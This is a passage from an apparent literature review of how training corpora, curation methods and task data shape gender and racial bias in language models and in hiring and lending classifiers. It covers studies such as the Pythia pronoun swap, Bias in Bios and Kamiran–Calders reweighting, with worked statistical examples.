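Five groups form ten pairs. If two rankings agree on eight of the pairs and disagree on two, tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The corpus was a poor guide to the models' racial associations. White people ranked first in the Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models often ranked Black people first. The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, while in the Pile Indigenous people held that place for 86 of them. Corpus and models agreed mainly in ranking Pacific Islanders last. The models' rankings by gender followed the corpus more closely, though less so in larger models. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the models' associations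 align with the corpus regardless of model size, but their results for race do not support this.

Some of the mismatch may come from how mentions were counted. "White" and "black" are also ordinary colour words, and in medical text "white" often appears in "white blood cells". The researchers tried software that separates these meanings but found it too slow for so large a corpus. Raw counts are also higher for any group that the corpus mentions often, which pointwise mutual information would correct for. A shortage of data is a less likely explanation, because the match was no better for diseases that appear often in the Pile.

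A model's design can also affect what it learns from a corpus. For *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained models of several designs on a medical corpus and two general web corpora, and tested whether a patient's group changed the models' tendency to prescribe opioids. The paper reports that the differences between groups varied with both the corpus and the design, often unpredictably. Models trained on the medical corpus prescribed too much for some ethnic groups, including American Indians, and too little for elderly patients.

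Neither study concerns jobs or loans, and both use explicit labels for race. A hiring system usually receives information about race through names, addresses and colleges. So even a close match between counts of the word "Black" and a model's answers would not show how the model treats a résumé with a typically Black name. On current evidence, auditors have less reason to rely on corpus counts for race than for gender.

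### Age and gender in online media and generated résumés

Most gender associations in text resemble real differences between occupations, so it is hard to separate the influence of text from that of the workforce. Age is an exception. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although census data show no systematic age gap in the American workforce. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2025), they analysed 1.4 million images from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and nine language models trained on text from sources such as Reddit and Google News.

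The researchers also had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, Nature Asia reports, and when ChatGPT later rated the résumés, it scored older men higher than women. The women's résumés also showed less experience, according to Stanford University (2025), although the model had started from the same information for both sexes.

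This experiment is more relevant to hiring than a count of pronouns. It shows how an association could lower an applicant's score in two steps, first when a model drafts a résumé and then when a model rates it. An applicant who supplies her own dates and jobs would avoid most of the first step's effect, but one who asks a chatbot to fill in a sparse résumé might not. The ratings alone do not show whether the model rated women lower because of their names or because of the shorter careers it had invented for them.

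The link to training data is weaker here than in the OLMo study because OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's corpus, so researchers cannot check whether it portrays women as younger than men. Actual workforce demographics are very unlikely to explain the stereotype, since the census shows no such age gap. The model could have learned it from its corpus, from the people who rated its answers during post-training, or from both.

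### What a correlation leaves open

A base model learns only from its corpus, so its associations must come from the text. They develop during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small OLMo 2 model's overall score on a test of stereotyped sentences rose from 0.46 before training to 0.59. But a correlation between counts in the corpus and the model's outputs does not show which part of the text produced the association. A corpus may link nursing with women through pronouns, first names, novels, job advertisements and articles about the workforce. All of these reflect the same society, so they vary together from one occupation to another. A developer could remove every sentence that contains both "nurse" and "she" and find that a model trained on the remaining text still writes about female nurses, because that text contains the same link.

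The shared cause also means that a model may correlate with text it never saw. Dolma's counts partly follow the actual division of jobs, and so would counts from almost any large English corpus. An auditor can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely corpus and model agree once both have been adjusted for a third variable, in this case women's share of the workforce:

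r(c, m given w) = [r(c, m) − r(c, w) r(m, w)] / √[(1 − r(c, w)²)(1 − r(m, w)²)]

Here c is the corpus, m the model and w the workforce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the corpus and the model correlate at 0.8, the corpus and the workforce at 0.9, and the model and the workforce at 0.8. The numerator is 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08, the denominator is about 0.26, and the partial correlation is about 0.31. In this example, most of the apparent agreement between corpus and model reflects their shared agreement with the workforce. The corpus could still contribute to the model's bias, because a base model can learn about the workforce only through text, so the adjustment also removes some of the corpus's real influence.

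Cases where text and reality disagree are the most informative. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' rankings of groups and the actual prevalence of diseases. The models' rankings were usually closer to those in the Pile, especially for gender. This finding and the age gap in ChatGPT's résumés both support the view that models follow text even where it is wrong, but neither identifies the documents responsible.

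Bias is also harder to trace to its source once an employer or lender adds its own data. Suppose an engineering firm fine-tunes a model on ten years of hiring records, in which most successful applicants were men, and the model then prefers male applicants. If the model's original training corpus also links engineering with men, an auditor would find that the corpus predicts the decisions. But the auditor would find the same thing if the model had learned the preference entirely from the hiring records, in which case replacing it with a model trained on a more balanced corpus might change nothing.

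To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one set of data and hold the other constant, which open corpora make possible. In one experiment that Ai2 describes, researchers made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the literary documents with the most influence on its social reasoning, and its score on a test of that ability fell further than when they removed random documents of the same kind. The experiment concerned an ability rather than a bias, but researchers need the same comparison with random removal to show that certain documents cause a gender or racial association.

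## Experiments that filter, remix or rewrite pretraining text

Researchers can test whether text causes an association by changing the text, retraining the model and comparing the results. They can do this hundreds of times with word vectors. For language models, a full run of pretraining (training on the corpus to produce a base model) costs so much that researchers usually repeat a short part of it or use small models.

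### Removing documents and retraining word vectors

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, asked how much each document in a corpus contributes to its WEAT score. They defined the contribution as a difference between two scores:

contribution of a document = B(w) − B(w̃)

Here B is the WEAT effect size, w is the set of vectors from the full corpus, and w̃ is the set from the corpus without the document. One of their corpora contained 1.4 million *New York Times* articles, far too many to retrain the vectors once for each, so they estimated w̃ with an influence function, a formula for how a fitted model would shift if a small part of its data changed.

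GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, so removing a document means subtracting its table. For each word i on the WEAT lists, the new vector is approximately

w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − (1/V) Hᵢ⁻¹ (g̃ᵢ − gᵢ)

V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The gradients gᵢ and g̃ᵢ describe how the model's error changes as the word's vector moves, using the full counts for gᵢ and the reduced counts for g̃ᵢ. The matrix Hᵢ measures how sharply the error curves. If plenty of other text constrains the word's vector, the curvature is large and the vector barely moves.

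The researchers then checked the estimates by removing articles and retraining the vectors. They removed articles in sets because removing a single article changed the score less than rerunning the same training with a different random start. The estimates correlated almost perfectly with the actual scores, with an r² of at least 0.985.

In the newspaper corpus, science words were closer to male terms and arts words were closer to female terms (effect size 1.14). Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to this association (0.07% of the corpus) reversed it. Across both corpora and two WEAT tests, 38 of 40 targeted removals changed the score significantly, but only 2 of 36 random removals did. This contrast is very strong evidence that particular documents cause a measured association, because it rules out that removing any text would have the same effect.

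Many of the influential articles were easy to interpret. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the link between men and science, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. But some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science and arts words on the lists, so simple counts can miss important documents. In a second corpus, from Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that a count-based method picked lowered the score by 4%, while removing the ten that the influence function picked lowered it by 40%.

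Astronomy appears so often because "astronomy" was the rarest word on the science list. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so a handful of documents can change it a lot. The reversal also shows a weakness of WEAT, because a developer could delete a thousand articles and report a score near zero while leaving almost all the other text about men and women in science in place.

### Swapping pronouns during pretraining

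Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They had trained the Pythia models on the Pile in a fixed order and saved copies along the way, so they could go back to an earlier copy and repeat the rest of its training with altered text. They did this for four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the training text. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried the last 21%.

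They tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In one question, the model reads a sentence about a mover and a librarian and chooses whether "him" or "her" can replace "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 means no preference. Scores fell at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. The models remained almost as good at predicting the last word of a passage, a common test of language ability.

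A model that always answered "her" would also score about 0.5 if the questions covered male and female stereotypes equally, so a lower score does not prove that the model has lost its link between gender and occupation. But this cannot explain why the largest model fell below 0.5. The timing may also exaggerate the effect, because data used late in training has more influence on a model's behaviour (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*). Replacing all masculine pronouns is far more drastic than anything a developer would do to a commercial model's corpus.

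In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more selective change early in the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They picked occupations for which the model showed a stereotype on WinoBias, changed the pronouns in documents that mentioned those occupations to the less expected gender, and repeated a short stretch of pretraining. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences narrowed for both models, and for both typically male and typically female occupations. In this version of the test, the model chooses the occupation, not the pronoun, so a general preference for "she" cannot explain the result. The researchers repeated each run three times because even identical runs gave slightly different models.

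Nadkarni and colleagues showed in a related experiment that co-occurrence only partly explains how models learn facts. A model might learn that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both names. When the researchers replaced all such documents in a stretch of training, the model learned fewer facts of this kind, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. The learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name. If gender associations work the same way, removing co-occurrences will weaken but not eliminate them.

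### The CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet benchmarks

Much of the remaining evidence comes from two benchmarks that measure which of two sentences a model considers more probable. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The revised English version has 1,677 pairs on ten subjects, including race, gender, religion and age. The score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence:

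score = share of pairs with log P(stereotyped) / length > log P(alternative) / length

P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, and the length is in bytes. Researchers usually treat 50% as unbiased.

Each StereoSet example has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a nonsensical version of a sentence. In one example, the chess player is "Asian", "Hispanic" or "fox". The bias score is the share of examples in which the model prefers the stereotyped version to the anti-stereotyped one. The nonsensical version provides a separate check on language ability. Researchers commonly use a part of StereoSet with 2,106 examples, of which 962 concern race and 255 concern gender.

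Both scores count preferences without measuring their strength, so a model that slightly prefers every stereotyped sentence scores 100%. A model with strong stereotypes that point in opposite directions can also score 50%. Results for individual subjects are often imprecise because they are based on few pairs. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs on physical appearance, so a score near 50% on that subject has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for the full benchmark.

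Even 50% is a questionable baseline. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* tested an untrained copy of OLMo 2, which preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs but only 21% of the religion pairs. These preferences cannot reflect stereotypes, because the model had not yet learned from any text. They probably come from differences in wording and in how the software splits words into pieces.

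Researchers' doubts about the validity of the original CrowS-Pairs led to a revised version. Biderman and colleagues found that the Pythia models' scores on the revised version fluctuated during training, but did not determine whether the models' bias had changed or the benchmark was unreliable. As with WEAT, it is not known what a change of a few points means for hiring or lending.

### When stereotypes appear during training

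*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* evaluated more than 780 model checkpoints, including OLMo 2 models of three sizes and several groups of Pythia models. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, bias scores rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining, and then stayed roughly level. The model's general language ability also improved quickly over that period.

They also compared the models' preferences with word counts from the training text. One test sentence calls Italy a country full of lazy people, and its counterpart replaces "lazy" with "diligent". For each such pair they calculated a difference in pointwise mutual information (PMI):

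ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

The researchers counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then correlated these differences with the model's preferences, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks. This held for the small OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of the same size.

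According to the paper, a model learns stereotypes along with other common word patterns. This explanation is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. Across the saved copies of the small OLMo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs score and language ability correlated at 0.90, but any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly. The comparison with word counts is better evidence because it concerns individual sentences, but it is still only a correlation, since the researchers did not change the text.

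Later text can also influence bias, even if stereotypes form early. The pronoun swap in Pythia changed the results although it altered only the last part of training, long after the stereotypes would have formed. Bias scores may stay level in ordinary training because the text keeps the same mix of associations throughout.

Post-training changed the benchmark scores only slightly. The researchers also disrupted the part of a model that represents a group, which weakened its preference for stereotyped sentences, and then copied in undisturbed internal values to restore the preference. In three model families, values from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as that model's own values did. The researchers conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining to remove bias effectively. This conclusion may be too strong for hiring and lending,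 because the benchmarks measure the probability of sentences, while an employer acts on a model's answers. Thaler and colleagues found that post-training greatly changed how often OLMo wrote about women.

### Comparing 25 ways to build a corpus

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* also compares 25 models with 1 billion parameters that differ only in the recipe for their training corpus. Some recipes leave out a source such as Reddit, some mix two corpora, and others keep only the documents that a quality filter ranks highest. The table shows how the bias scores changed in four of the comparisons. DCLM-Baseline, Falcon+CC and Dolma 1.7 are open corpora of mostly web text.

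| Corpus | Change | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | Keep the top 10% by the DCLM quality filter | 56.05% → 59.75% | 61.68% → 63.68% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Keep the top 10% by the same filter | 59.15% → 57.30% | 61.92% → 62.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Keep the top 3% by a filter for educational text | 59.15% → 52.00% | 61.92% → 59.97% |
| Dolma 1.7 | Remove Reddit | 56.17% → 56.29% | 60.97% → 60.40% |

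The same quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for the other. It raised the StereoSet score for both corpora. Removing Reddit hardly changed the overall scores, but it brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks and moved the race scores in opposite directions.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers evaluated only one model per recipe. They also compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.84% to 52.77%, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. The difference between two such models therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (√2 × 1.21).

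By this yardstick, the fall of 1.85 points is unremarkable, and the rise of 3.70 points is about twice the typical variation. The confidence intervals also overlap in both cases. The evidence that the filter has opposite effects on the two corpora is therefore weak. The opposite changes in race scores after removing Reddit are no more certain, since race scores varied between seeds by up to 6.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 4.3 on StereoSet. The yardstick is imperfect because the models with different seeds were smaller and were trained on a different corpus.

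The 7.15-point fall in the CrowS-Pairs score with the educational filter is much harder to attribute to chance, and here the confidence intervals do not overlap. Filtering can therefore affect a bias score, even though this filter selected for educational content and not for fairness. But the StereoSet score fell by only about 2 points, so an auditor who saw just the CrowS-Pairs result would overestimate how consistent the improvement was.

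Mixing two corpora also had different effects on the two benchmarks:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline (the rest is Dolma 1.7) | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

On StereoSet, the model with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than the models trained on either corpus alone, so an auditor cannot assume that a mixture will score between the corpora it combines. On CrowS-Pairs, however, the score rose with every increase in the share of DCLM-Baseline, and the irregular pattern on StereoSet could partly be random variation. Curation has no dependable effect on these scores, but the results do not establish the exact effect of most recipes.

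### Rewriting sentences to balance a corpus

Counterfactual data augmentation tries to weaken an association by adding altered copies of sentences. Suppose a corpus contains this sentence:

The nurse said she had finished her shift.

A program swaps the gendered words:

The nurse said he had finished his shift.

If the original and altered sentences both stay in the corpus, "nurse" appears once with each gender. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this two-sided version from a one-sided one, which trains the model only on the altered sentences. A third variant, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gendered words with a certain probability and adds no copies, so the corpus stays the same size.

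A program that swaps gendered words has to analyse the grammar, because "her" becomes "his" in "her shift" but "him" in "the doctor called her". Some swaps make no sense, such as a man who is pregnant with his second child, and others falsify history, such as men campaigning for the right to vote that only women lacked. Parihar and colleagues warn that such text ignores the social context of gender and can make a model worse at ordinary language. They propose having a larger language model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarding the rewrites that are most ambiguous to the smaller model. They report that this reduces gender bias without harming the model's language ability.

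Swapping pronouns also leaves many proxies for gender in place. A sentence changed to be about a man may still mention netball or a women's college, much as "debiased" word vectors keep "nurse" close to "receptionist". Race is harder to swap because English has no racial pronouns. A program has to alter names or explicit references to race instead, and it may leave dialect, places and institutions unchanged.

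### Small models as a test bed

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested several of these methods on a small model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. Training took about 30 hours of GPU time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older language model still in wide use. The short training time let them run control experiments that larger studies often lack. They measured bias by averaging the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

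Counterfactual augmentation added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. This clearly reduced the bias score. Adding the same number of unswapped duplicates reduced it only a little, so most of the improvement came from the gender balance itself. Repeating the augmented training with four random seeds gave similar results.

The researchers then tested ways of handling toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus. Deleting them reduced bias substantially and made the model slightly worse at language. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences hurt the model's language ability by a similar amount but reduced bias less. When the researchers instead had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias hardly fell, possibly because the rewritten text carried that model's own biases. Replacing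 objectionable text with synthetic text may therefore reduce bias less than deleting it.

The small model is a reasonable stand-in for BERT, because Trhlik and colleagues found that a range of debiasing methods changed bias and language ability very similarly in both. Its results are less certain to apply to the generative models that employers and lenders now use, because BERT-style models learn mainly by filling in missing words. The researchers recommend using small models like this one to find promising methods, which developers should then test on larger models.

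### What an auditor can infer from a filtered corpus

The benefit of deleting toxic sentences depends on how a filter recognises them. The developers of C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that this blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations, such as "gay" or "lesbian", although many of these pages were neither offensive nor sexual. It also removed text in African American English and in English associated with Hispanic writers at several times the rate of text in white American English.

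A bias benchmark may not reveal this kind of loss. A model that has seen little African American English might misread a cover letter written in that dialect, even if it produces no more stereotyped sentences than before.

An auditor therefore cannot determine from a developer's statement that it "filtered the corpus for harmful content" whether gender or racial associations became weaker or stronger. To judge the effect, the auditor would need the filtering rule and the share of text by and about each group that the rule removed. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the filter, using several random seeds and more than one evaluation measure.

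Few buyers of a commercial model can get such evidence. Without it, an auditor should give the statement almost no weight and test the finished system.

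## Experiments that change or reweight the task data

Employers and lenders can rarely change a model's training corpus, but they often control the task data, such as the past hires or loan files they use to fit the model to a decision. They can also look for a pretrained model with a low association score. Researchers have tested whether changing the task data or choosing such a model makes a classifier fairer, mostly on public datasets that stand in for private hiring records.

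### Association scores and classifier errors

Many developers have lowered the association scores of word vectors, assuming that this would make systems built on them treat groups more equally. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption with hundreds of models. They trained vectors with the word2vec and fastText algorithms and measured gender associations with WEAT. They then raised or lowered the scores, either by removing certain sentences before training or by moving the vectors of chosen word pairs closer together or further apart afterwards. Finally, they trained a system on each set of vectors and compared its errors between groups.

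One task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. For this, the researchers used the same WinoBias sentences about occupations as the pronoun-swapping experiments on Pythia. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. WEAT and the error gap had no consistent relationship across tasks, algorithms and languages. In coreference resolution, the two correlated moderately for word2vec and not at all for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the share of hateful tweets that the system caught correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers moved the vectors, and negatively when they removed sentences.

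Even before the researchers altered anything, changing the algorithm reversed the gender gap in the system's precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hateful). With fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for tweets attacking men than for tweets attacking women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower. An auditor could not have predicted the direction of this gap from the corpus alone.

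Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures had often concerned different stereotypes. One WEAT test compares mathematics with the arts, for example, while WinoBias compares occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors and computed WEAT from WinoBias's own occupations and pronouns. The correlation with the coreference gap was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original WEAT lists.

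However, the reanalysis changed two things at once. Katô and Miyao also used the WinoBias occupations, along with similar words, to raise and lower the associations. Their result therefore shows that moving "physician" towards "he" makes a system more likely to link the two words in a sentence. It is weaker evidence that a score from unaltered vectors predicts a system's errors.

For hate speech, the correlations stayed weak even with matching lists, ranging from −0.14 to 0.33 for gender and from −0.23 to 0.24 for race. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hateful, whereas coreference depends directly on the words that WEAT compares. A résumé screener also judges a whole document, so it probably resembles the hate speech task more than coreference. Even with vectors that had a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system's F1 score (an accuracy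 measure from 0 to 1) was about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

*Bias in Bios* (2019), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, introduced the closest public substitute for hiring records, a collection of 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. The occupations range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. The team found the biographies by searching Common Crawl for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. A classifier has to predict each person's occupation from the rest of the text. Researchers infer gender from the pronouns, which they usually delete before training.

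The usual measure of bias is the true-positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier recognises as belonging to it. The true-positive ratio compares women with men:

ratio(y) = P(predicted y | she, actual y) / P(predicted y | he, actual y)

If a recruiter used such a classifier to search for surgeons, a ratio below 1 would mean that it missed a larger share of the female surgeons than of the male ones. Unlike the selection-rate ratio, this measure covers only people who have the occupation. However, recognising someone's current job is a different task from judging whether to hire them.

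Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used the biographies to test whether a classifier inherits its bias from the pretrained model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. They measured how strongly it associated each occupation with gender by comparing the probabilities of sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse", correcting for how probable each pronoun was with the occupation hidden. They then altered either the model or the biographies, fine-tuned again, and compared the gaps in the 28 occupations with those of the unaltered version.

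| Change | Correlation with the original gaps |
|---|---|
| Debiasing the pretrained model | 0.96 |
| Balancing the biographies by gender | 0.94 |
| Skipping pretraining | 0.93 |
| Adding Gaussian noise to the model's word vectors | 0.90 |
| Adding uniform noise to the model's word vectors | 0.67 |

The debiasing method subtracts a gender component from the model's vectors, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors. The 0.96 figure comes from applying this method at 50 times its standard strength. The method reduced the association in the pretrained model, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

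The version without pretraining is the most informative because it cannot have inherited anything from the pretraining corpus. Its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained version, but its gaps were similar, so the biographies alone are enough to produce them.

A regression then compared the two possible sources:

log ratio(y) = b₀ + b₁ × (model's association for y) + b₂ × (women's share of biographies for y) + controls

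Across the pretrained versions, b₂ was 0.633, so a rise of 10 percentage points in women's share of an occupation's biographies went with a true-positive ratio about 6.5% higher (e^0.0633 ≈ 1.065). Reducing the model's association by 0.3, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

For the unaltered model, the regression explained 3% of the variation with the model's association alone and 50% once it included women's share. Steed and colleagues' conclusion that the task data explain almost all of the bias in this task is too strong for that model, because half of the variation remained unexplained.

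### Why balanced counts leave a gap

Even if women's share of the biographies predicts the gap, equalizing the shares may not close it. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies of the more common gender in each occupation, and the gaps barely changed, however far they took the balancing. They explain that the counts are only a proxy for deeper differences in the data, because discarding biographies does not change the context in which the remaining ones use their words.

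An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier separates surgeons from nurses only by whether a biography mentions caring for patients.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Women who mention care | Men who mention care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 100 | 900 | 60% | 30% |
| Nurse | 900 | 100 | 90% | 90% |

Care is mentioned in the biographies of 330 surgeons and 900 nurses, so the classifier labels everyone who mentions it a nurse. It correctly labels 40% of female surgeons and 70% of male surgeons, a ratio of 0.57. If the employer keeps only 100 biographies of each gender in each occupation, 90 surgeons and 180 nurses mention care, so the classifier learns the same rule and the ratio is still 0.57. The number of women can nevertheless predict the gap across occupations if women in male-dominated jobs tend to have biographies that differ most from the typical one.

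The pretrained model can be a second source of bias. Steed and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, which tend to flag harmless comments containing words such as "gay". When they removed all mentions of such words from the task data, the pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93 with the original), while a model without pretraining lost it (0.09). The bias that remained must therefore have come from the pretraining corpus. The same could happen in hiring if the task data contain very few applicants from a minority group, although the study did not test this.

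In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this work with BERT at the bank Wells Fargo. Balancing the biographies again had almost no effect, although they write in the abstract that even slight changes to co-occurrence rates have a significant effect. The gap shrank in every occupation when they removed gender proxies from the text by deleting the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in the model's representation. An employer who tried this with résumés would have to keep the proxies that are also real qualifications.

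Balancing has worked better in other experiments. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) tested it with a small neural network as the classifier. Making the overall numbers of men and women equal changed little, because they were already similar. Weighting the examples so that gender was also balanced within occupations reduced the gap but lowered accuracy somewhat. On a second dataset, of tweets, a similar method cut the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. Discarding examples led to lower accuracy than reweighting them, because it left less data for training.

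These results do not directly contradict those of Steed and colleagues, who fine-tuned a whole language model. A large model may be better at detecting the remaining differences between men's and women's biographies, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement. An employer therefore cannot assume that balanced task data will produce a fair classifier, and has to measure the gap after training.

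### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic about correcting a model before a buyer fine-tunes it. They trained RoBERTa to predict occupations on half of the biographies, while a second classifier predicted each person's gender from RoBERTa's internal representation. They also trained RoBERTa to make the gender predictions fail. They then fine-tuned the model on the other half, as a buyer might, without further correction.

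| Training | Gap in true-positive rates (points) |
|---|---|
| Second half only, no correction | 13.83 |
| Both halves, no correction | 12.59 |
| Both halves, correction on the first | 11.99 |
| Second half only, with correction | 9.61 |

The evidence that the correction partly survived fine-tuning is weak. The gap fell from 13.83 to 11.99 points, but two-thirds of that fall also occurred without any correction, because the model had trained on more biographies. The remaining 0.6 points is about as large as the variation between runs, of which there were only three. Correcting the model during the final training reduced the gap much more.

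The evidence for transfer is better in hate speech detection. On a set of artificial test sentences, a measure of wrongful flagging fell from 21.50 to 17.67 with extra training alone, and to 10.02 when that training included a correction. But when the researchers transferred a model corrected on biographies to coreference resolution, its gap was 9.27, larger than the 8.04 of a model never trained on biographies. A buyer therefore can't assume that a correction for one task will help with another.

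Jin and colleagues also corrected their model on labelled examples of a task, which may be why some of the effect lasted. Steed and colleagues only subtracted a component from their model's vectors. Whether the buyer fine-tunes the whole model could also matter. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a classifier on its output. Removing gender information from that output lowered the gap on the biographies from 16.68 to 13.52, while accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.5%. Fine-tuning cannot undo the correction when the weights are fixed, but most of the gap still remained.

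### How reweighting works

A model normally learns by minimising its total error over all examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's error by a weight, so the model minimises

total error = sum over examples of wᵢ × errorᵢ

In a widely used method from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, the weights make group membership statistically independent of the outcome. If group g and outcome y were independent, their joint share of the data would be P(g) P(y). Their actual share is P(g, y), so the weight has to satisfy

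w(g, y) × P(g, y) = P(g) P(y)

which gives

w(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y)

Combinations that are rarer than independence would imply get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

Suppose a lender has records of 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B. It approved 30 from A and 15 from B, so the overall approval rate was 45%.

| Past decision | Applicants | Calculation | Weight | Weighted number |
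|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 30 | 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 | 0.75 | 22.5 |
| A, denied | 20 | 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.20 | 1.375 | 27.5 |
| B, approved | 15 | 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| B, denied | 35 | 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.35 | 0.786 | 27.5 |

In the weighted data, both groups have an approval rate of 45%, and the selection-rate ratio has risen from 0.50 to 1. The overall approval rate and the size of each group are unchanged.

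The model's own decisions may still be unequal after reweighting, which cannot neutralise a proxy that perfectly predicts past decisions. Suppose every approved applicant lived in certain neighbourhoods and every denied applicant lived elsewhere. A model trained on neighbourhood but not group will learn this rule whatever the weights, and will still approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

Reweighting also leaves wrong labels in place. If the lender wrongly denied ten of the 35 rejected applicants in group B, those ten are still labeled "denied". The model still learns to reject people like them, although each now has a weight of 0.786 instead of 1. The 15 approved applicants get more weight, so reweighting mainly helps people who resemble those the lender already approved.

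Equal approval rates also do not imply equal errors. Suppose the labels are right, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. A model that approves 45% of each group must reject at least a quarter of the creditworthy applicants in group A and lend to some people in group B who will default.

### Who bears the cost of reweighting

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this last problem in a simulation where every label was correct. Each dataset contained 10,000 people in two groups, A and B. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population. The outcome to be predicted occurred in 10% of group B and in about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, which gave six conditions. The researchers repeated each condition 3,000 times and trained models with and without the Kamiran–Calders weights.

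The main measure was the false-negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. In hiring, these would be qualified applicants whom it rejects. When group A was a minority with the lower rate of the outcome, reweighting a logistic regression narrowed the difference in false-negative rates between the groups from 15.8 to 2.6 percentage points. When group A was a minority with the higher rate, the difference narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but much of that reduction came from the model missing more people in group A, whose false-negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%.

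The cost to the group with the higher rate depended on its size:

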